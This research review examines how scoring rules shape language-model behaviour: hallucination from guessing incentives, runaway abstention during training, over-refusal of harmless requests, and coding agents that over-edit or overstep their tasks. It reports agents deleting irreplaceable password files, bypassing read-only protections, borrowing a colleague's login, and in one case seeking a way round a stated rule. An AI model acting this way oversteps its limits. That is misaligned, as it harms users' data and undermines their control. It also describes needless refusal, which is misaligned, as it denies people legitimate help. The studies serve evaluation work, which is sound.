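Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models set λ to zero, and that this is one reason models still state plausible falsehoods. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", even a guess with one chance in 365 of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no such credit. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing falsehoods.

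Developers use these scores to choose training methods and decide which models to release, which can favour guessing even if nobody intends it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this with a safeguard in a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model answered each factual question twice and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject it. If each wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard would raise the average score per question from 0.05 to 0.28.

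Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, as some human exams do. With the penalty stated, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models they tested at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result isn't quite comparable with the others, because in that case they had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain. Stating the penalty alone did not make the models cautious enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to answer nothing.

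Training experiments show the same effect more directly than the argument about how tests shape development. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on factual questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 32.5% of the test questions. Afterwards it never abstained. Its correct answers rose from 23% to 37%, and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 63%.

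### Changing the reward for abstaining

The obvious remedy is to reward abstaining more, but models can then abstain too often. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable questions and questions with no determinable answer, such as one that asks for *x*² + *y* without saying anything about *y*. On the unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. They varied the penalty for abstaining on an answerable question.

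Suppose the model would answer half of such questions correctly if they were answerable, and would explain the gap correctly if they were not. With no penalty, it should abstain when the chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds 33%. A penalty of 0.5 raises that threshold to 50%, and a penalty of 1 raises it to 60%.

| Penalty for needless abstention | Abstained on answerable questions | Answerable questions correct | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
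|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 48.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 36.2% | 46.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 57.1% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 57.2% | 68.1% |

When needless abstention carried no penalty, the model declined more than a third of the questions it could have tried to answer. Adding a penalty removed most of the extra caution, but the model also tried to answer more of the unanswerable questions. The slight rise in the last column between penalties of 0.5 and 1 goes against the prediction and may be due to chance.

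Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned −1. If abstaining earns *r*, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold for answering | Granite (2 billion parameters) abstained | Qwen (4 billion) abstained |
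|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Both models abstained more as the reward for abstaining rose, as the rule predicts, but Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining within a narrow range of rewards. Always abstaining was probably not its best policy. At a reward of 0, it still answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. Answers that accurate earn 0.43 points on average, more than the 0.3 it would get for abstaining. But the test had only about 100 questions, so this estimate is based on about 21 answers.

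In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that an even smaller reward for refusing could make a model refuse almost every question. They trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When refusing also earned 0, an agent trained from scratch refused 1.7% of questions and answered 49% correctly. When refusing earned 0.05, it refused 99.9% and answered none correctly, although a reward that small justifies refusing only when the chance of success is below 5%. Agents that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples refused only 24% of questions, even when refusing earned 0.2. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than a search with many steps, so an agent that can't yet search well may settle on refusing before it learns anything better.

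### How training can silence a model that should answer

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such collapses. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and a refusal scores 0. Half the training questions are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. Answering an easy question then earns 0.5 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.25 points across all questions, compared with −1.25 for answering everything and 0 for refusing everything.

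A model could improve by learning to tell easy questions from hard ones, but it can improve faster by answering fewer questions of both kinds. The same parameters influence its decision on every question, and each hard question pushes them towards refusal six times as strongly as each easy one pushes them towards answering. The model therefore stops answering the easy questions along with the hard ones.

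Once the model has gone silent, training has little power to bring it back. Let *v* be the internal score that determines the probability *P* of answering, with *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*v*)). Training changes *v* in proportion to

*P*(1 − *P*) × (average gain from answering).

The first factor is 0.25 at *P* = 50% and about 0.001 at *P* = 0.1%. When a model rarely answers, training has very few correct answers to reward.

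The KL anchor ought to pull the model back towards its starting behaviour, but its pull on *v* is

β × *P*(1 − *P*) × (*v* − starting *v*),

which contains the same shrinking factor. If the model initially answered 88% of questions, the pull when it answers 0.1% is less than 2% of the pull when it answers half, even though it has moved much further from where it began. The anchor's total penalty for complete silence is also limited. For this starting model it is about 2.1 × β, or 0.02 points at β = 0.01, while going silent improves the average score by 1.1 points. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would keep pulling, but standard RLHF doesn't use one.

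At the KL-anchored optimum, the model would still answer the easy questions, but training gets stuck before reaching it. Training may eventually get unstuck, but this can take an extremely long time. Meanwhile, the average score rises from −1.1 towards 0, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/time, so a developer who watched only the average score would see steady improvement.

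According to Che and colleagues, the collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question must lose points on average.
- The questions must share a limited set of parameters that turns the model's internal signals into a decision.
- Abstaining must be an action the model can take during training.

In the systems they analyse, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. If each question had its own setting, for example, training with a weak anchor would come close to Chow's rule.

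The first condition fits the results of Jha and colleagues well. Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the medical questions correctly. That is above the 37.5% threshold, where it rarely abstained, and below the 50% threshold, where it abstained 78% of the time. Qwen started at 67.5%, above every threshold, and never abstained on more than 41% of questions. Two small models are not conclusive evidence, but the change came where the theory predicts. The search agents fit the condition less well. Those that had first learned from a stronger model's examples initially answered about 53% of questions correctly. Even when refusing earned 0.8 points, which puts the threshold at 80%, they refused only 44% of questions, so a model doesn't always learn to refuse everything when that would score higher than answering everything.

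### Ten steps to silence

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen models with short trivia questions, mixing easy and hard ones so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each.

The researchers followed 500 held-out questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from essentially 100% to 0.8% or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

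A comparison run traced the collapse to the reward signal from the hard questions. When the researchers removed that signal and left everything else the same, including the anchor, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%. In the collapsed model, the training signals from the reward and the anchor had both fallen to almost zero, as the theory predicts.

The 7-billion-parameter model started out more cautious, answering only about half of the questions it could answer. By the tenth step it too had almost stopped answering, and it stayed that way for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, and by the end its median probability of answering was back at 100%, though the mean was only 65%. The theory allows for such a late recovery, but this was a single run, so the timing is weak evidence about other models.

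These experiments show that the collapse can happen, but they don't show that it is common. The researchers chose the mixture of questions to satisfy the first condition, and they did not test refusals in free-form text. They note that two other methods, TruthRL and TIAR, reduced false answers without runaway refusal. Both used a penalty of 1, so answering every question breaks even at a success rate of only 50%, which the models may have reached on their training data.

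### When the intended penalty disappears

GRPO can also change the penalty through group normalisation, which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and then divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose seven of eight samples abstain and the eighth is a wrong answer that loses 4 points. The group's average is −0.5 and its standard deviation is 1.32, so the wrong answer's adjusted score is −3.5/1.32, or −2.65. The adjusted score would be the same if the wrong answer had lost only 1 point. A lone correct answer gets +2.65. When only one sample in the group answers, a wrong answer therefore counts exactly as much as a correct one, whatever penalty the developer chose. The effective penalty is 1 instead of 4, which lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 80% to 50%.

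Under the intended rule, a model should abstain from a question it has a 60% chance of answering correctly. When answers are rare, however, normalised training pushes it to answer, though the intended penalty still pushes it to abstain when answers are common. Che and colleagues show that the two pressures balance at an answering rate that depends on the size of the group. They confirmed part of this by training a small decision layer on top of a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect.

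Normalisation may explain why a reward of 0.05 made the search agents stop answering, but it did not cause the collapses in the trivia experiments, which didn't use it. In a group that contains only wrong answers and refusals, dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.05 points count as much as a difference of 1. Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, such groups outnumber the other mixed groups that affect abstention. They call the result an "abstention trap".

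Their remedy is a reward that depends on the group of samples. Abstaining loses a point if at least one sample is correct and gains a point if none is. In the first stage, they apply this reward to only part of the training data. On the rest, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns nothing. The table shows the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
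|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Fixed rewards (+1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Group-dependent reward, two stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

The remedy produced more correct answers than fixed rewards, but also more wrong ones. This may be partly because it lowers the threshold for answering. If seven other samples all attempt an answer, then before normalisation, answering gives the eighth a higher expected reward whenever its chance of success is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed rewards. So a model that is right one time in four would learn to answer.

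*TIAR* (2026) also makes the reward for abstaining depend on difficulty, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. Because the reward is zero at a 50% success rate, the threshold stays at 50%. This strengthens the signal for questions far from the threshold, but it does not let a developer choose a more cautious rule.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. When people use the model, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below Chow's threshold. A developer could require 80% confidence for medical questions and 50% for trivia without retraining the model.

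The reward for reporting confidence *c* is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is a version of the Brier score, and the expected reward is highest when *c* equals *q*, the true probability that the answer is correct. The training signal is 2(*q* − *c*), which weakens only as *c* approaches *q*, so a model that reports zero confidence in answers that are usually right is still pushed strongly to raise it.

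The Brier score alone would reward a model for being certain, even certain that its answer is wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average, but it would earn 1 if it deliberately gave wrong answers and reported 0%. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers, and prove that it has to be worth more than 1 point. With 2 points for a correct answer, the honest attempt averages 1.39 and deliberate failure still earns 1.

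They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mixture of questions. With the threshold applied, it answered about 80% of the questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the larger model answered 98% of the questions, and its accuracy was 94%. However, the researchers measured confidence by applying a simple trained readout to the model's internal activity. They did not test whether a model could learn to state its confidence reliably in words, which is what most users would see.

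### Giving the model a target

A user could also state the required reliability in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. If the user asks for reliability *p*, a wrong answer loses *p*/(1 − *p*) points, which makes *p* the threshold under Chow's rule. An earlier attempt by other researchers failed because the model abstained equally often whatever the target. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) had trained a separate model for each penalty. According to He and colleagues, it argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every preference about risk.

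He and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to group normalisation. Most groups contained only one or two different scores. A group with one score gives the model nothing to learn from, and in a group with two, dividing by the standard deviation removes the target's effect. When the researchers dropped that step, penalties at high targets became large enough to make training unstable, since the penalty is 9 points at a target of 90% and 99 points at 99%. They gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training, which leaves the threshold unchanged.

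The resulting 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still well below the 90% requested. Putting the normalisation back made the model unresponsive to the target again, which is good evidence for the diagnosis.

This model learned to abstain during training but didn't collapse, possibly because many training prompts set low targets, which favor guessing. Averaged over all targets, always answering would have broken even at about 58% accuracy under the initial rewards and about 41% under the final ones. Che and colleagues' first condition may therefore not have held, though neither group tested this.

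He and colleagues also compared their method with an existing one that trains models to report confidence. Across all test questions, they measured the average shortfall from the target and a score that rewards correct answers and penalizes errors according to the target.

| Model size | Method | Average shortfall (percentage points) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Confidence report | 9.0 | 0.235 |
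| 4 billion | Stated target | 1.3 | 0.214 |
| 30 billion | Confidence report | 2.5 | 0.236 |
| 30 billion | Stated target | 0.1 | 0.261 |

With a stated target, the smaller model met the targets better than with a confidence report but withheld too many useful answers, while the larger model did better on both measures. When each benchmark counts equally, the larger model falls short by 8.3 points with a stated target and 9.2 with a confidence report, because both methods do badly on the hardest factual questions. A stated target also gives finer control. The confidence reports came only in steps of 0.1, so a user could not usefully ask for 85%.

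*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to Kalai and colleagues, argues that a language model cannot detect that it lacks grounds for an answer, so rewarding abstention can only teach it to say "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples. That seems too strong. On competition mathematics, as the target rose, the wrong answers of the model trained by He and colleagues disappeared much faster than its correct ones, so it must have had some information about which answers were correct. The objection has more force on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, where even the 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. Better incentives did not teach it to tell reliably which facts it lacked.

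### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training involves a similar choice, except that the model declines because helping could be dangerous. Developers generally treat helping with a harmful request as worse than refusing a harmless one. If it is nine times as bad, a model should refuse any request that is more than 10% likely to be harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%, and most requests just above it are harmless. Refusing a harmless request is an omission, which researchers call over-refusal.

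*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most models markedly over-refuse after safety training. Of two existing methods it examined, one refused few harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones, while the other refused harmful requests well but often refused many more harmless ones. One would expect this trade-off from moving a threshold.

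Current models differ widely in how often they refuse. Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology research prompts in May 2026. The prompts came in sets of three with the same framing: one benign, one borderline and one dual-use, meaning the research could also serve a harmful purpose. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

Weidener and Brkić found that models with high refusal rates were not necessarily good at telling risky prompts from harmless ones. Their score is 1 if a model refuses every risky prompt and no harmless one, and 0 if it refuses both equally often. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked seventh for how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests. Simple refusal rates also did not capture hedged but partly helpful answers, which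 half of the models assessed for them gave to dual-use prompts.

*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) similarly found that, across 21 models, how often a model refused harmless requests was almost unrelated to how often it complied with harmful ones (a correlation of −0.03). If the models differed only in where they set the threshold, those that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones. Many of the needless refusals seemed to be reactions to superficial features of the request. For example, Llama 3 8B declined to create a website because it would feature "debatable content".

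A developer can therefore reduce over-refusal with little added risk by teaching the model to make finer distinctions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training on harmless prompts paired with similar prompts that the model should refuse. In two models, this training cut needless refusals of prompts near the boundary by 48 and 53 percentage points, while correct refusals fell by 3 and 4 points.

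## Do coding agents do more than they are asked?

Developers can often train coding agents without a rater by running tests, small programs that check whether the agent's code works. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real Python problems, some tests fail until the agent solves the problem, and others already pass and must keep passing. The agent can't see the tests that fail at first.

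These tests penalize the two errors very unequally. If the agent leaves out a function the task needs, a hidden test fails and the attempt earns nothing. If it adds a function nobody wanted, it loses nothing unless the addition breaks something that a test checks. If that happens 2% of the time, the inclusion threshold is 0.02/1.02, so an agent trained only to pass should make any change with more than about a 2% chance of being needed. This incentive is close to that of a rubric that penalizes only omissions. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most training for code repair has rewarded correctness alone.

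*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a function with a mistake in one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types and handled missing values. This version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

### Bigger patches, mostly because of tests

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the successful patches (sets of submitted code changes) of 28 automated systems with those human developers wrote for the same problems. The median system made 122% more changes than the developers did.

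In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested whether each change in a patch was needed, because size alone doesn't show that the extra changes were useless. They collected 7,660 successful patches by 18 models working in GitHub's Copilot agent. They split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. In their example, an agent fixes a date function, but also adds a type check and a debugging message and renames a variable. Only removing the fix makes a test fail, so one block in four is needed. They graded the developers' patches the same way.

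On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many when test files are excluded. Of the edits that the tests did not require or could not grade, 61% were tests and 13% were documentation. Many of the added tests were useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

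The hidden tests don't explain these additions well. The benchmark restores its own test files before grading, so an agent gets no direct credit for writing more tests, though writing them may still help it check its own work.

The agents' code was at least as lean as the developers' by this measure. On average, 88.7% of the agents' code blocks were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers did, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features, agents and developers scored about the same.

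Task tests are a crude standard, though, because a third of the developers' own code blocks could be removed without making a test fail. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write short programs that ran the changed code with and without each unneeded block, and compared the results with the developer's version. The table shows how the comparison changes as the definition of "needed" broadens.

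| A block counts as needed if removing it… | Agents | Developers | Models better than developers | Models worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| makes a task test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | 11 | 3 |
| does that, or loses behaviour that the developer's patch also has | 92.5% | 97.0% | 0 | 12 |
| does that, or changes behaviour at all | 97.8% | 97.0% | 14 | 1 |

The second definition favours developers because their own patch is the standard. An agent loses credit for solving the problem in a different but reasonable way. The third is too generous, since it treats behaviour nobody asked for as needed. So the study doesn't support the simple claim that agents pad their code, nor does it show that they write tighter code than people.

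It does show that, of the agents' remaining unneeded blocks that the researchers could check, 89% changed what the program did. In 45% of cases, the developer's version behaved as if the block were absent, which suggests that the agent had added something unrequested. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself, and only 4% was left over from debugging.

On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks also left more unneeded code (the correlation between success and the share of code that was needed was −0.59). That would make sense if extra code sometimes met a requirement the agent was unsure about. But on SWE-bench Verified there was almost no relation, and 17 models from four providers are a small sample. The study left out failed patches, so it can't show how often extra code broke something or how often an agent did too little.

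### Does rewarding correctness make edits larger?

Some direct evidence comes from small models that repair single functions. Ke and colleagues trained two Qwen models with a reward only for correct repairs, and the models' edits grew during training. The table shows the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, before and after training. Verilog is a language for designing circuits.

| Task | Correct repairs | Correct and no larger than the reference fix |
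|---|---|---|
| Python, before | 86% | 61% |
| Python, after | 90% | 47% |
| Verilog, before | 57% | 37% |
| Verilog, after | 68% | 8% |

An unequal penalty should produce this pattern. The pattern could also arise because rewriting a whole function is easier than finding the bug in it, which is roughly the explanation Ke and colleagues give.

Oversized repairs suggest that both explanations may be partly right. Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 working functions, so they knew the smallest fix. They later examined 530 repairs, by five leading models, that passed the tests but changed far more than necessary. About 64% added checks or fallbacks, which could protect against a requirement the model had missed. About 63%, including many of the same repairs, rewrote how the function processed its data, which already worked, so the rewriting gave no such protection.

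### Actions outside the task

An agent can also go beyond its task without writing any code. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 500 harmless tasks to catch agents that do too much. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of a company's live passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

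The researchers included a task only if a scripted cautious agent could finish it and set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. They applied fixed rules to a log of each agent's actions and the state of its files to determine whether it had overstepped. The table shows how often agents overstepped with three models that the researchers ran in all four products.

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
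|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. The model was the same in both, so its training rewards can't explain the difference. Overstepping also didn't seem to improve results, since OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the other tools, although the researchers excluded its runs that timed out.

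In a smaller set of 76 tasks, agents overstepped much less often when the prompt stated the permitted scope. GLM-4.6 in Claude Code never overstepped with that statement, but did so 17.1% of the time without it. Removing the statement raised the rates for the other two models by 12 and 17 percentage points. Decision theory predicts that an agent will overstep more when it is less sure what the user wants, but an agent with equal penalties for omission and excess would also make more mistakes about a boundary it hadn't been told about.

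The size of the effect is uncertain too. When the researchers varied the wording, files and distractions at random across the full set, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. The rules for flagging violations may also have been too strict. A person who checked 50 runs agreed with about three quarters of the flagged violations, and all the false alarms came from one type of trap.

These figures do not measure how often agents exceed their instructions in everyday use, because every task includes a temptation to do so. *SNARE* (2026), which searches for scenarios likely to provoke this behaviour, reports it in 19.5% of harmless tasks.

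The ranking of products also depends on what counts as excess. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine jobs such as running or testing one function. OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, in 53% of these runs. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in 28%, but left behind unrequested files in 79%. Many of those files were test scripts, which the task allowed when needed. The agents also did too little, often acting without reading the files the function depended on.

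### Continuing real sessions

Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise an artificial test. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to avoid this by starting from 100 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. They cut each session partway through. A second model, the auditor, then continued it for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and simulating the results of the agent's commands. A judge model read the whole session but assessed only what the agent did after the cut.

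When a judge compared the continuations with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, nearly the same rate as for the sessions they came from (43%). It picked scenarios that an auditor invented from scratch only 29% of the time. In 900 audits, no agent stated that it was in a test, though five seemed to raise the possibility.

Lim and Neo steered the sessions towards three situations and tested three models, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

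| Situation | Excess | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions, such as why the code is slow | The agent edits files | 6% to 31% |
| The agent's login fails and a colleague's is in a nearby file | The agent uses the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
| A file that the agent needs to change is read-only | The agent gets round the protection | 87% to 94% |

The questions come closest to a choice between doing too little and doing too much. Kimi K3, which had the highest rate, reasoned in one session that a question about software builds "might be inviting a solution" and then edited a file. That resembles the inclusion rule, though we can't tell from one transcript where the habit came from. The rates may also overstate how common serious cases are. A person who checked ten of these audits disagreed with the judge on three, where the agent had changed only comments or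 documents.

Uncertainty about permission explains most, but not all, of the high rates for locked files. An agent may reasonably treat a read-only file as a fault rather than a prohibition. When the researchers added a written project rule against editing such files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely. Kimi K3 still bypassed it in 13 of 100 sessions, and in one of these it acknowledged the rule and looked for a way around it.

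The measured rate for the colleague's login is probably too low, because in some sessions the agent never came across the login. The auditor and judges were also from the same model family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which could have affected that model's results.

None of these studies of actions trained a model, so none shows that unequal rewards cause agents to overstep. The closest claim is Moonshot's speculation, reported by Lim and Neo, that training on long tasks caused the "excessive proactiveness" it noticed in its model Kimi K3. Testing whether unequal rewards cause overstepping would require training copies of one agent with and without a penalty for out-of-scope actions, then running both in the same product.

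### Why a cost ratio for chat is wrong for actions

Readers can skip excess text, but a programmer reviewing a patch can't safely skip a useless block of code, and nobody can ignore a deletion. Qu and colleagues cite two cases of deletion: in 2025 an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records, and in 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor erased a company's live database and its backup.

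Suppose that leaving rubbish in a folder does one unit of harm and deleting a file the user needs does 50. The agent should delete a file only if it is more than 50/51, or about 98%, sure that the file is rubbish. With the 4-to-1 ratio from the chat examples, which penalizes omission more than excess, it would delete any file with more than a 20% chance of being rubbish. For a file with a 30% chance, deleting does 35 units of harm on average and leaving it does 0.3. Even at 90%, deleting does 5 units and leaving it does 0.9, so asking is best if the question bothers the user less than leaving the file would.

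No single ratio between the penalties for omission and excess would suit everything an agent does. An unwanted test file takes up a minute of a reviewer's time, and version control (software that keeps earlier copies of code) can undo most edits. But it can't recover a deleted password that existed in only one file, or recall a sent message. Omission can be harmful too, as when an agent fails to stop a program that is filling up a disk. The ratio should therefore depend on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it.

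Averages can hide this kind of harm. On a ten-point scale of overreach, where 1 is the least concerning, the three models Lim and Neo tested averaged between 1.4 and 1.5, and about seven sessions in ten scored 1. That average would be reassuring for chat, but when an agent has access to a company's data, most of the expected harm may come from one session in a thousand. Hidden tests give that session no special weight, and an agent can pass them all even if it deletes the only copy of the passwords while fixing the bug.

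## What happens when excess is penalised directly?

The simplest way to discourage excess is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward for every token in the answer. This partly compensates when raters or tests barely penalize useless text, but it also penalizes useful text.

Take the ten candidate points again, with a penalty of 4 for each omission and 1 for each surplus point, and add a charge of *c* for every point in the answer. An unwanted point now costs 1 + *c*. A wanted point still avoids the penalty of 4 but incurs the charge, so including it saves only 4 − *c*. In general, the cost ratio falls from *a*/*b* to

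(*a* − *c*) / (*b* + *c*),

and the inclusion threshold rises from *b*/(*a* + *b*) to (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*).

An added penalty of 1.5 brings the ratio down to 1 and raises the threshold from 20% to 50%. The assistant then keeps four points instead of eight, the right number for a user who minds both errors equally. A flat penalty can therefore correct for raters who penalise omission too heavily, as long as the developer knows how heavily raters and users each weigh omission against excess. It can also cancel a reward model's learned use of length as a shortcut. If the model adds 0.002 for every word, a penalty of 0.002 per word removes the incentive to write more.

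A direct charge causes problems when some points matter much more than others. With a charge of 1.5, the warning about runny eggs, which one person in fifty needs, is included only if omitting it does more than 124 times as much harm as reading it. Without the charge, the threshold is 49 times. A warning whose omission does 100 times as much harm is therefore left out, although users are better off with it, while serving suggestions that 60% of users want would stay in.

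Unnoticed omissions make this worse. If a judge notices only a quarter of them, the average penalty for an omission falls from 4 to 1, which is less than the penalty for including a point. The assistant then scores best by leaving out even a point that every user wants.

### Charging only some answers

Early corrections penalised length at a flat rate. In experiments with DPO, Park and colleagues added a length term to the training objective. Lamparth and colleagues point out that, at its theoretical optimum, this gives the same policy as a fixed penalty per token. The term shortened answers, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in reward among the trained models' own answers in 11 of 12 penalised settings, so much of the length shortcut remained.

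Removing length from the reward model can also remove useful information. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Bu and colleagues with two such methods. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but also lowered the reward model's accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer.

Later methods make the charge depend on the question or on the quality of the answer. *APR* (2026) surveys several that estimate a question's difficulty from how often the model answers it correctly, or take the shortest correct attempt as the target length. One common design charges only correct answers. In the version that *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes, a wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns

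1 − α × *f*,

where *f* rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer relative to other correct answers to the same question. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length earns 0.9, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. A wrong answer can't gain anything by being short. An omission that makes the answer wrong therefore keeps nearly its full penalty, and brevity matters only among answers that are already correct.

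*Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains agents to judge computer code, penalizes an unusually long attempt only if it scored at least 0.9 and at least a quarter of the attempts at the same task tied for the top score. This spares rare successes on hard tasks. In a comparison run with the penalty always on, the median attempt shrank from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, the agent took 7 turns instead of 10, and its success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

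A developer can also aim the penalty at the useless parts of an answer. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalises reasoning that exceeds the median length of the correct attempts, and puts most of the penalty on the steps that contributed least. The F-beta reward of Ryu and colleagues does something similar for sentences. Unlike a flat penalty, both methods need a reliable way to tell which parts are useless.

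If the right length is known, the developer can write the ratio between the penalties for omission and excess into the reward. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to imitate users and compares each imitation with the user's real reply. An imitation close to the real reply's length incurs no length penalty. Outside that range the penalty grows linearly, and more steeply for imitations that are too short. This is linlin loss with a tolerance band. An ordinary question to an assistant, however, comes with no real reply to measure against.

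### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Charging only correct answers requires a clear line between right and wrong, which most chat questions lack. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, instead multiply every answer's reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length),

where the average is taken over the sampled answers to the same prompt. With α = 0.33, the value they chose, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

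When a length penalty is subtracted from the reward, a model can make up for a bad answer by keeping it short. In one comparison, every strength of subtracted penalty led to rapid shortening and worse performance. Multiplying the original reward by a length penalty instead limits the gain from brevity. An answer with zero reward stays at zero, and shortening an average-length answer can raise its final reward by at most a third. An omission from such an answer therefore can't raise the final reward if it loses more than a quarter of the original reward. Cutting the answer in half still raises the final reward if it loses less than about 12% of the original.

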